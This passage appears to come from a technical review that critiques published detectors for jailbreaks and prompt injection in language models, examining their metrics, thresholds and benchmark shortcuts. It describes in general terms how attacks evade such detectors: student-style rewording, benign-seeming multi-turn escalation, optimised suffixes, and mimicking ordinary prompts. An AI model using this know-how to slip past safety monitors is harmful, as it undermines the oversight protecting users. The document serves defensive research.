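The main accuracy figure for T3 is FPR@95. Ganguly and colleagues define it in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but their numbers appear to be shares of harmful prompts. Every rate they report corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 520 for AdvBench and out of 200 for HarmBench, which are the sizes of those harmful sets. The safe test set had 15,000 prompts. T3's 15.8% on AdvBench is 82 out of 520, and its 58.5% on HarmBench is 117 out of 200.

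The results on OR-Bench, a test with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, support the same conclusion. T3's best rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives that rate. Five weak detectors also had an F1 of exactly 0.8333, which is what a detector that accepts every prompt would get if safe prompts are the positive class (2 × 1,500 / (2 × 1,500 + 600) = 0.8333). If harmful prompts were the positive class, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of only 0.44.

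Safe prompts were therefore almost certainly the positive class, which is a common convention in research on unusual inputs. FPR@95 is then the share of harmful prompts that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. Every detector in the comparison flags about 5% of safe prompts, and the rates show how many harmful prompts each one misses:

| Test set | Missed by the better T3 version | AUROC of that version | Fewest missed by another method |
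|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 0.994 | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 0.991 | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 0.968 | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 0.968 | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 0.862 | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3 with logits) |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 0.810 | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3 with logits) |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 0.728 | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
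| XSTest | 81.4% | 0.679 | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The first three sets contain offensive or hateful text. Perspective API is a commercial service for scoring such text, and PolyGuard and Llama Guard are trained safety classifiers. "With logits" means the researchers used Llama Guard's probability that a prompt is safe, not just its label.

T3 was excellent on OffensEval and clearly the best on AdvBench. On HarmBench, it missed well over half of the harmful requests, while Llama Guard missed far fewer. On XSTest, which mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar ones that are harmful, the AUROC was 0.68 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.58 for the one-class SVM, the latter not much better than chance.

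Ganguly and colleagues claim a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval by comparing T3 with DuoGuard, another classifier, which missed 75.2%. The improvement is about 26-fold compared with Perspective API, which beat T3 on CivilComments. Some of the 100% miss rates reported for other classifiers are also weak evidence of their quality. The researchers converted yes-or-no verdicts into a few fixed scores, so in some cases probably no threshold accepted 95% of safe prompts without accepting every prompt.

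T3's accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the tests with a larger, four-billion-parameter embedding model, the better T3 version missed 31.4% of OffensEval, compared with 2.0% in the main experiment. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it missed 28.4%. T3 still beat the other detectors of unusual inputs in these runs, but a developer can't assume that it will stay as accurate with a bigger embedding model.

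### Scoring one prompt at a time

Recall and coverage both need the distance from a new prompt to other new prompts, so T3 can't compute them for a prompt that arrives alone. When Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, they grouped requests into batches of 32. If too few requests were ready, the system either waited or scored a smaller batch. Batching made the filter fast enough that checking unfinished answers every 20 tokens added only 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. These experiments didn't measure how well T3 detected attacks.

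Expected recall for a safe prompt is k/n, where n is the number of prompts in the batch. If the developer scores half of 40,000 safe prompts against the other half with k = 5, expected recall is 5/20,000 = 0.00025. In a batch of 32, it is 5/32 = 0.16, more than 600 times higher. A model fitted to the first value would score the second as extremely unusual, even for ordinary prompts. The developer therefore has to fit the model with batches of the size used in operation, a step that Ganguly and colleagues don't mention.

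The other prompts in the batch matter even more. Suppose a single attack arrives with 31 safe prompts. Its ball extends to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is a safe prompt. A reference prompt is also a random safe prompt, so by the symmetry argument above, it lies inside the ball with probability k/n. The probability is the same for a safe prompt's ball, however strange the attack is, because a more distant attack gets a larger ball. As long as the safe traffic and the reference set come from the same distribution, recall and coverage cannot be used to tell a lone attack from a safe prompt.

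In a batch containing only similar attacks, the neighbours are close together, so the balls are small and no reference prompt falls inside them. Recall and coverage are then both 0, and the attacks stand out. The theorems describe this situation, since they assume all new prompts come from one distribution. In ICICLE's *Tutorials* for a packaged version of Forte, the evaluation function also takes normal and anomalous images as two separate lists. If T3's evaluation likewise kept harmless and harmful prompts apart, it partly measured whether harmful prompts arrived together.

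Ganguly and colleagues tested how much each pair of features contributed. With all four features, T3 missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful prompts on four datasets. With only precision and density, which work for a single prompt, it missed 21% to 35%. The test used an easier set-up than the main experiment, where T3 missed 16.7% of RealToxicityPrompts, one of the same datasets. Even so, 21% to 35% is the better guide to what a typical operator can expect, because attacks in real traffic arrive among mostly safe prompts.

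An operator could also keep a fixed pool of safe prompts and score each new prompt as if it had arrived with them. The operator can then compute recall and coverage, but any attack is again the only one among safe prompts, and in that case the two features add nothing on average.

### Plain requests and differences in style

Ganguly and colleagues present AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct as tests of adversarial and jailbreak attacks. The 520 entries in AdvBench, the 200 in HarmBench and the 100 in MaliciousInstruct are plain harmful requests. Evaluators normally turn such requests into attack prompts by applying a jailbreak method, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report doing so. The JailbreakBench set may include some disguised prompts, because its rates are all multiples of 1/293, which suggests a set of 293 prompts, while the standard list has only 100 harmful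 requests.

These tests mostly measure how well a method detects what MLCommons calls hazards. They contain few attacks, so they are weak evidence about a new jailbreak family. WildGuardMix is a better test because it includes adversarial prompts. On its human-labelled part, T3 missed 36.6%, compared with 59.9% for the best other method. However, Ganguly and colleagues counted all adversarial prompts as harmful, even when the underlying request was harmless. Detectors therefore got credit for flagging harmless requests in a jailbreak format, and classifiers that correctly passed them lost points.

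Much of T3's success could also come from detecting differences between datasets, the kind of shortcut that Fomin found in probes. Several of the toxicity sets are made up of social media posts or comments, while the safe prompts are instructions and conversations with an AI assistant. T3 is not trained on harmful examples, but a model of safe instructions can still score a harmless post as unusual.

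To check whether T3 has learned something about harm or only the format of the posts, an evaluator would score harmless posts from the same sources, such as the inoffensive ones in OffensEval. Accepting 95% of them would show that it has learned something about harm, while flagging most of them would show that it has learned the format. The main comparisons can't settle this because their safe test prompts came from the general safe corpus.

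The same doubt applies to the results across subjects and languages. After fitting T3 to general safe prompts, Ganguly and colleagues found that it missed 0.9% of harmful coding prompts and 0.4% of harmful prompts about human resources. On harmful prompts in 14 languages, the AUROC of the one-class SVM stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. They conclude that harmful content has the same geometric signature everywhere. But a detector could produce similar results by flagging any specialised coding question, or anything from a multilingual toxicity dataset.

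These detectors can respond strongly to a prompt's subject. In another experiment, the reference set contained only mathematics, and nearly all methods could separate it from philosophy, literature and cooking. This is useful for a maths tutor that should stay on topic, but it also means that a recipe can score as atypical as an attack.

T3's results were weaker when safe and harmful text came from the same source. On OR-Bench, it missed at least 22.2% of harmful prompts. On hh-rlhf, Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred response in each pair as safe and the rejected one as harmful. The two often differed by a phrase or a word, and no method did significantly better than chance. This is an unusually hard test, since a rejected response isn't necessarily harmful. Still, we would expect this pattern if part of T3's accuracy elsewhere came from differences between sources.

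### Do attacks have to be atypical?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections are out of distribution "by definition", because they must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. On the poster for the same work, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues write only that harmful prompts "tend to deviate" from typical ones. A filter that relies on this tendency will miss harmful prompts that resemble typical ones, and attackers can look for such prompts.

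The stronger claim conflates falling outside what the model's safety training covers with being rare in ordinary use. A jailbreak has to fall outside that training, but it can still resemble prompts that ordinary users write. People ask models to play characters, continue stories and explain chemistry every day, and an attack can use the same forms. A direct question about a harm that nobody has labelled needs no unusual wording. The argument is most convincing for meaningless suffixes and strange encodings, which do depart from ordinary language.

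The experiments with T3 provide direct evidence against the stronger claim. Ganguly and colleagues also tested two simple distance scores on the same embeddings. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far a prompt is from the nearest safe prompts. Mahalanobis distance measures how far it is from the average safe prompt, adjusted for how much safe prompts vary in each direction.

| Test set | AUROC, nearest neighbours | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
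|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.67 | 0.54 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means harmful prompts usually looked more typical than safe ones. On AdvBench, about 73% of the time, a random harmful request was closer to the average safe prompt than a random safe prompt was. One likely reason is that real safe prompts vary widely, while benchmark requests are short and written in plain English. A filter using either score would have to block many honest users to block most of these requests.

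T3 did much better on AdvBench than these scores did, so the harmful requests were distinguishable in some way. Its features can identify prompts packed unusually close together, as well as prompts far from everything else. But a tight cluster of benchmark requests is a property of the benchmark, and one of those requests might not look unusual if a single user sent it.

The best evidence for the premise comes from HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful commands as a student's questions so that they look like ordinary educational use. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset. T3 missed only 2 of 46 HILL prompts, with an AUROC of 0.98, so a prompt can look innocent to a person and still be atypical by T3's measure.

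With only 46 prompts, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 15%. The safe test prompts also came from Dolly, so the test doesn't show whether T3 would accept a real student's question in the same style as the attacks. If T3 flagged such questions too, it would be detecting the template rather than the attack. Another safe-only detector, covered in the next section, failed on attacks that resembled benign use.

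None of these tests involved an attacker trying to get past T3. An attacker who knows that a filter checks for typicality can copy the length, tone and subject matter of normal prompts. Attacks are then still possible but harder to write, particularly if the disguise has to leave the harmful request clear enough for the model to answer.

### Unusual but honest prompts

A typicality filter can also block safe prompts of kinds that few people send. A prompt written in a regional dialect, for example, may be far from the reference set. If the threshold accepts 95% of safe prompts, the 5% it blocks will be spread unevenly among users. People with uncommon jobs or ways of writing are likely to be blocked repeatedly, while most people never notice the filter.

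Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 reduces this kind of over-refusal by 75%, based on OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that models often wrongly refuse, along with harmful ones. The better T3 version had an FPR@95 of 22.2%, lower than DuoGuard (43.5%) and PolyGuard (53.2%) but higher than Llama Guard 3 (14.8%).

These percentages are shares of the 600 harmful prompts, of which T3 missed 22.2%. Every method was set to refuse about 5% of safe prompts, so the result can't show that T3 refused fewer of them than the other methods.

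The OR-Bench test was also easier than it sounds. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a new T3 model to 3,500 safe OR-Bench prompts and tested it on another 1,500, rather than using the model they had fitted to general prompts. The detector had therefore learned to treat this style of alarming but harmless prompt as normal. The researchers suggest that Llama Guard did better because it overfitted to the dataset, but T3 was the method they had fitted to the dataset's own prompts.

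A proper test of over-refusal would fit T3 to ordinary prompts, set the threshold on a separate set of ordinary prompts, and count how many of OR-Bench's safe prompts T3 flags. No one has yet reported that number. The more practical finding for now is that an operator can make known borderline prompts score as typical by adding a few thousand similar safe examples to the data T3 is fitted to. As in a two-class vote, these examples can also help similar harmful prompts pass.

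Ganguly and colleagues added a safety analysis written by GPT-OSS-20B to the start of each prompt before computing the embeddings. The detectors then missed more of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, as the share missed rose from 22.2% to 32.7% for the Gaussian mixture and from 25.2% to 41.0% for the one-class SVM. The researchers think the explicit safety labels moved borderline safe prompts closer to harmful ones.

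Operators can build a basic detector with far less data than T3's main experiments used, since the AUROC levelled off at around 0.90 with 1,000 safe examples. But a small sample is most likely to miss rare uses, and even a modest false positive rate blocks many safe requests in a busy service. The reference set therefore needs examples from as many real uses as possible.

### Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection

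Some methods compare a prompt with one specific safe text instead of with ordinary use. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measure the cosine distance between the embeddings of a suspect prompt and a clean counterpart, which they call drift. A large drift suggests that the suspect prompt contains something extra, such as an injected instruction.

The data came from LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails designed to manipulate an AI email assistant. Sekar and colleagues sorted the attacks into five categories and used GPT-3.5 to write a clean version of each. They also generated pairs in which both texts were clean. On 51,603 test pairs, half of which contained an attack, the three best embedding models detected about 94% to 95% of attacks and the fourth detected 82%. The reported false positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%, though the reported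 precision and recall imply rates of 0.3% to 4.1%.

"Zero-shot" normally means that a method works without training examples of the task. Sekar and colleagues describe their method as zero-shot "after the fine tuning", in which they trained each embedding model on pairs of injected and clean emails from the same dataset to place the two far apart. The training pairs covered the same five attack categories as the test pairs, so the results show detection of known families. Any claim about zero-day prompts would require a test on attack families left out of training.

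The pairs weaken the claim further because a new email has no clean counterpart. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the counterparts under an instruction to remove malicious behaviour while keeping the original task. An operator would have to run a similar rewrite on every incoming message, and a rewriter that can reliably find the malicious part has already done most of the detection. The rewriter's mistakes also affect the score. In four of the five example pairs that Sekar and colleagues published, the "clean" email still asks for a confirmation message to the attacker's chosen address, so the drift reflects only the removal of the surrounding tricks.

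Even the threshold depended on information an operator wouldn't have. The procedure limited false positives to a target of 3% and aimed to flag about half of all pairs, which was the actual share of attacks in the test set.

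## Reading signals inside the model

An attacker can hide a harmful request in ordinary wording, but the attack fails unless the model understands the hidden request and answers it. The model's internal activity may therefore reveal an attack that the text doesn't. LADE used a small part of this activity, the probabilities of the first answer token. Other detectors use hidden states, which the model computes before it writes anything.

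*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this in models that accept images as well as text. Liang and colleagues trained a small classifier at each layer to separate safe questions from plainly harmful ones, then applied these classifiers to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. On average, the classifiers gave jailbreaks a lower estimated probability of harm than plain harmful requests, but a clearly higher one than safe questions. Liang and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly change the model's output and leave traces of the harmful request in earlier layers.

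An operator needs access to the model's internals to use such traces. The company serving a closed model has that access, but its customers usually don't. Each detector also works with only one model, because another model has different hidden states. After an upgrade, the operator has to run the stored examples through the new model and fit the detector again.

SALLIE and kNNGuard compare hidden states with those of labelled attacks. Several other detectors try to manage with few jailbreak examples or none.

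### An autoencoder trained on safe inputs

Liang and colleagues call their detector LoD, for Learning to Detect. In its first stage, the classifier at each layer ℓ turns the hidden state h_ℓ into a probability of harm:

S_ℓ = sigmoid(w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w_ℓ and the constant b_ℓ. LoD keeps only the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate. It then represents each input as a short list S, with one probability per remaining layer instead of thousands of numbers.

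The second stage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Liang and colleagues trained it on the lists from safe inputs only, so it should rebuild other lists less well. The score is the squared difference between the list and the rebuilt version Ŝ:

δ = |Ŝ − S|²

Suppose a safe question gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and the autoencoder returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.2). The error is 0.01. If a jailbreak gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) and the autoencoder returns (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

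LoD uses no jailbreaks for training, but it isn't a purely one-class detector. Its autoencoder needed 320 safe inputs, and its layer classifiers also needed 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful questions. Those harmful questions matter a great deal, because the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48 on the three models when Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw hidden states instead of the classifiers' probabilities. Attacks then usually looked more typical than safe inputs, just as harmful requests did with simple distances in T3's embeddings.

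With the probabilities, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 for all five attacks on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. Two of the attacks alter images by automated search, and one of these also adds an optimised text prefix. The other three manipulate the prompt in other ways. The safe test inputs were 400 questions from the SEED-Bench dataset. With safe questions from MM-Vet v2 instead, the average AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest for a single attack was 0.891.

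These AUROCs are still high, but the errors on safe inputs show a practical problem. Liang and colleagues set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the errors on about 200 other safe inputs:

| Model | Threshold | Mean error on SEED-Bench | Mean error on MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.106 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.080 |

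Liang and colleagues report F1 only for SEED-Bench, where LoD scored 0.988 on LLaVA. That score implies that LoD caught every attack and flagged about ten of the 400 safe questions. But the mean error on MM-Vet v2 was above the threshold on every model, so the same thresholds would probably block a large share of its safe questions.

Some of the attacks may also have been easy to recognise by their format. On LLaVA, the errors for an attack that encrypts the request were all between 0.44 and 0.54, while those for another attack ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. The narrow range suggests that the error depended more on the shared layout than on the request inside it. The study could have tested this with harmless requests in the same encrypted layout, but it didn't include any.

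### Detectors that use safe examples alone

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests a one-class detector fitted only on 414 safe questions from MM-Vet v2. The detector measures each new input's Mahalanobis distance from those questions in the hidden states of LLaVA's layer 16. It distinguished safe questions from three collections of attacks with an AUROC of 0.994, but the safe test questions came from the same dataset as the 414 used for fitting.

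They also tested JailDAM, an earlier detector that fits an autoencoder to embeddings of safe inputs from CLIP, a general model for images and text. Its AUROC was 0.913 on familiar safe questions and one attack collection, but fell to 0.706 when they added ordinary text instructions and questions about medical images to the safe test data. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of attacks, but its precision, the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, fell from 94.9% to 56.9%.

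The errors explain the drop. They averaged 0.099 for familiar safe questions, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. The detector rated the medical questions slightly more suspicious than the attacks only because it had no examples of them. The researchers didn't report the same check for their hidden-state detector, so its score of 0.994 doesn't show that it would avoid this mistake.

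### Measuring alignment with refusal

With plainly harmful examples as well as safe ones, a builder can look for a more specific signal. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, use the refusal direction, a direction among a model's hidden states that is closely tied to whether the model refuses. Earlier research that they cite found one in each of 13 chat models. It is the difference between two averages:

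r = mean hidden state of harmful prompts − mean hidden state of harmless prompts

The cosine similarity cos(h, r) measures how closely a hidden state h aligns with the refusal direction r. The same research found that optimised suffixes get past a model's safety training by weakening this alignment.

Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the alignment at several layers and token positions. The resulting 15 numbers form what they call a fingerprint. RTV uses Mahalanobis distance to find unusual fingerprints. For a fingerprint f and a group of prompts with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

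D(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A prompt that is 0.15 above the mean on both has a distance of 1.5. A prompt that is 0.15 above the mean on one and 0.15 below it on the other has a distance of 6.7, although each number is just as far from its mean as in the first prompt.

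This is useful because Derya and Sunar found that their attack changed the alignment inconsistently across layers. Its fingerprints had values near zero, in a region that neither harmless nor plainly harmful prompts occupied. RTV needs only harmless and harmful prompts for calibration, and it detected the attack with an AUROC of 0.99.

The result covers only attacks with optimised suffixes, and the test used an attack that Derya and Sunar had built against an earlier detector, JBShield. They designed RTV after studying this attack's fingerprints, so jailbreaks influenced the choice of what to measure even though the calibration set contained none. The AUROC is good evidence that the fingerprint captures something about optimised suffixes, but it provides little evidence about role-play or a request split into pieces, which may get past a model's safety training without leaving the same pattern.

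### Following a prompt's neighbours through the layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, also use safe and plainly harmful examples, but track how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. They expect a safe prompt to stay near other safe prompts, and a jailbreak to start closer to harmful requests and move towards safe prompts in later layers as the attack suppresses refusal.

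Their detector, MTK, describes each prompt by the ranks of its nearest safe neighbours in a fixed reference bank, computed at every layer. A simplified version with one neighbour would use

r_ℓ(x) = rank of the closest safe prompt among all stored prompts, ordered by their distance from x at layer ℓ

If the closest entry at each of four layers is a safe prompt, the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1. A jailbreak might give 20, 12, 3, 1, which means that 19 harmful prompts were closer than any safe one at the earliest of the four layers. An outlier detector fitted only to sequences from safe prompts then flags unusual sequences. One suitable detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that are separated from all the others after few splits.

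Ranks don't change if all the distances grow in proportion, so at any single layer MTK loses the same information as a nearest-neighbour vote. But MTK can flag a prompt whose ranks change unusually between layers. A vote or an average over layers doesn't record the order of these changes.

On Llama2-7B, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.94 over ten attacks, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Compared with seven other defences, MTK had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous. At a threshold that caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama2-7B, MTK flagged 5% of ordinary safe prompts and 2% of the dangerous-sounding ones. A detector that mainly responded to alarming words would flag a larger share of the dangerous-sounding prompts than of the ordinary ones.

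However, the harmful examples and the attacks may have shared requests. Zhang and colleagues list AdvBench as a source of harmful prompts for the bank and also generated their attacks from it. A jailbreak should be easier to recognise in early layers if its original request is in the bank or closely resembles one there. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one attack family in MTK's released data repeats a single request throughout. A stricter test would keep the requests used in the attacks out of the bank.

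### Comparing distances to safe and malicious prompts

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) adds known jailbreaks to the comparison. It uses a contrastive score to avoid JailDAM's mistake of treating unfamiliar safe inputs as malicious.

RCS takes the hidden state at the last token from a middle layer. To choose the layer, the researchers measured how well each one separated safe from malicious prompts in 100 similarly worded pairs. A small network then reduces the hidden state from, for example, 4,096 numbers to 256. Training moves prompts from the same dataset closer together, pushes different datasets apart, and separates the average safe prompt from the average malicious one.

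The first version of the score, MCD, treats each training dataset as a bell-shaped cluster and compares Mahalanobis distances to the nearest clusters:

s_MCD(x) = distance to the nearest safe cluster − distance to the nearest malicious cluster

The other version, KCD, uses the straight-line distance to the k-th nearest training example of each kind, with k = 50:

s_KCD(x) = |z − z₅₀(safe)| − |z − z₅₀(malicious)|

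Here z is the reduced hidden state, scaled to length 1. In both versions, a higher score means the input is relatively closer to the malicious examples. For example, distances of 0.6 to the safe examples and 0.4 to the malicious ones give a KCD score of 0.2.

The training data had 1,000 safe and 1,000 malicious inputs. Of the malicious inputs, 300 came from AdvBench and 700 came from two collections of jailbreaks, which included text and image attacks. The test data had 1,000 safe and 900 malicious inputs. These came from datasets not used in training, except for 150 malicious inputs from a collection that also supplied training examples. Those 150 used an attack type that the researchers had held out of training, in which the request appears as text inside an image.

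| Model | Version | AUROC | Attacks caught | Safe inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | KCD | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | KCD | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | MCD | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

The figures are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, for one of the chosen layers in each model. The ranking was good even though almost all the sources were new. But the researchers had set the threshold on data resembling the training set, and that threshold flagged between 10% and 24% of the new safe inputs. An operator would need a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks. The results also combine all the malicious sources, so they don't show how many attacks RCS caught from the held-out type.

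Training the small network to keep datasets apart could encourage the source shortcuts that Fomin found. Testing on new sources reduces that concern, and two of those sources contained both safe and malicious inputs. The choice of token matters more than the network. With KCD on LLaVA, averaging the hidden states over all tokens reduced the AUROC from 0.977 to 0.727, while leaving out the network and using all 4,096 numbers reduced it only to 0.961.

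Adding malicious examples also improved JailDAM. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and subtracted its error from the first one's. On the same test, AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915. The share of attacks caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, and the false positive rate fell from 27.1% to 24.4%.

### Attacks designed to look benign

The researchers also tested RCS on SafeMTData, a collection of attacks that start with seemingly harmless requests and gradually become more malicious over several turns of conversation. They used 100 of these attacks as the test set and added between 0 and 50 others from the collection to the training data, repeating each test five times.

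With no SafeMTData examples, accuracy was 11.2%. All the test samples came from a collection of attacks, so this should mean that RCS caught about 11 in 100. Performance rose sharply with only five examples and levelled off between five and fifteen. RCS still detected the original attacks reliably. The researchers conclude that fewer than ten representative jailbreaks per cluster of similar attacks are enough.

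The appendix of *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* attributes the failure to a lack of malicious examples, which turns RCS into a one-class detector. But the experiment changed only the number of SafeMTData examples and apparently kept the other 1,000 malicious inputs, about 700 of them jailbreaks. If so, RCS missed nearly nine in ten of the new attacks even with hundreds of known jailbreaks for comparison. That would be a worse sign for detecting zero-day prompts than the paper's explanation implies.

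The recovery is useful for updating a filter, because collecting five or ten examples is feasible once someone has identified an attack. After the update, however, the test measures whether RCS can recognise other attacks from a family in its training data, so it is no longer a zero-day test. The researchers tried this with only one new collection, and five or ten examples may not be enough for a family whose attacks differ more from one another.

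### Why a few examples make such a difference

The best score for separating two known kinds of prompt is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p(x | malicious) / p(x | safe)

The numerator measures how common prompts like x are among malicious prompts, and the denominator is how common they are among safe ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging prompts with a high Λ catches at least as many attacks as any other test with the same false positive rate.

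A one-class detector estimates only the denominator. Three invented cases show what it can miss:

| Prompt | p(x \| safe) | p(x \| malicious) | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar but harmless medical question | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| A benign-looking attack, with no examples of its family | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| The same attack, after the builder adds examples | 0.02 | 0.4 | 20 |

The one-class detector scores the medical question as far more suspicious than the attack, because prompts like the question are 200 times rarer among safe prompts than prompts like the attack. A contrastive score correctly gives the medical question a low value, but it also passes the attack until the builder adds examples that raise the estimate in the numerator. Adding them changes neither the attack nor its density among safe prompts.

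Both versions of RCS approximate this ratio. If safe and malicious prompts each form a single bell-shaped cluster, and the clusters have equal volumes, then

ln Λ(x) = ½ (D²_safe − D²_malicious)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance to each cluster. MCD subtracts the distances without squaring them. The researchers say that their score always rises and falls with the true ratio, but this isn't quite right. Distances of 3 and 1 give an MCD score of 2 and a log ratio of 4, while distances of 10 and 8.5 give a lower MCD score of 1.5 but a higher log ratio of 13.9. MCD can still work well in practice, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that it is the best possible test.

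The more serious limitation is that the lemma assumes the tester knows the distribution of malicious prompts, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A new attack family changes that distribution, so even a perfect likelihood ratio for known attacks may be a poor test for new ones.

To explain why so few examples helped, the researchers estimate the number n needed to measure a new cluster accurately:

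n ≥ C × (r + 1) / ε² × ln(2K / δ)

Here r is the number of directions in which the cluster mainly varies, ε is the acceptable error in the score, K is the number of malicious clusters, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 44 × C examples. The experiment fits the formula only if the constant C is between about 0.1 and 0.3, but the researchers didn't measure C and gave only a sketch of the proof. The formula makes it plausible that a compact cluster needs fewer examples, but it doesn't predict that five or ten will be enough for another attack.

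Claiming that a detector needs no attack examples therefore means assuming that attacks differ from safe prompts in whatever it measures. LoD depends on some layers' estimates of harm staying unusual, RTV on the attack disturbing the model's alignment with refusal, and MTK on the prompt's neighbours changing in a recognisable way. The SafeMTData result shows that an attack can stay close to safe prompts even in hidden states that separate many other attacks well. The test didn't include these three detectors, so it doesn't refute their assumptions, but detectors said to need no attack examples should be tested on such attacks too.

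### Attention features compared with embeddings

Another possible signal is attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the one the model is processing. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) measures how strongly a model attends to its system prompt, on the theory that jailbreaks draw attention away from the safety instructions there. The detector runs the user's prompt through a small separate model whose system prompt contains an instruction, such as to refuse any request to disregard instructions.

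The small model generates one token, and the detector records that token's attention to each token of the system prompt, for every attention head in the last layer. A system prompt of 20 tokens and a layer with 32 heads would give 20 × 32 = 640 numbers. The detector standardises the numbers within each head and passes them to a random forest. Because the detector doesn't use the protected model's internals, even a customer of a closed model can run it. But it measures the small model's response, which may differ from the protected model's.

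Siska and Sankaran trained the random forest on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 synthetic safe prompts. They tested it on 269 known jailbreaks, 577 new ones and 2,000 ordinary questions. For comparison, they trained random forests on text embeddings with the same training data, and asked GPT-4 to judge the prompts directly. All the F1 scores are for thresholds with a precision above 99%:

| Signal | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks |
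|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 without safety tuning, as judge | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety tuning, as judge | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At this precision, an F1 of 0.86 means that the detector using Phi-2's attention caught about 76% of the new jailbreaks. Siska and Sankaran emphasise the comparison with ada-2, which caught about 51%, but the fairer comparison is with the better embedding, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which caught about 59%. The attention detector did equally well on known and new jailbreaks.

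The new jailbreaks were new only in a limited sense, because a system of several LLM agents generated them starting from the attack categories in the collection of known jailbreaks. They may include new strategies, but Siska and Sankaran didn't hold out a family of attacks that share a mechanism. The comparison also favoured attention in one respect, because the researchers tried different instructions in the system prompt and reported the best result on the new jailbreaks, while the embeddings had no system prompt to adjust. The safe test prompts were ordinary information-seeking questions, so this test doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a novelist's role-play.

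The result also depends heavily on the model. The method caught only about 45% of the new jailbreaks when it used attention in Phi-3.5-mini, even though that model is newer and larger than Phi-2. Phi-3.5-mini has had safety tuning, and it gave refusals or similarly cautious answers to 41% of the new jailbreaks, compared with 8% for Phi-2. Siska and Sankaran therefore suggest that safety-tuned models may be less suitable for this method, but two models are too few to establish that. RTV, by contrast, needs a model that has learned to refuse.

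### When the attacker knows about the detector

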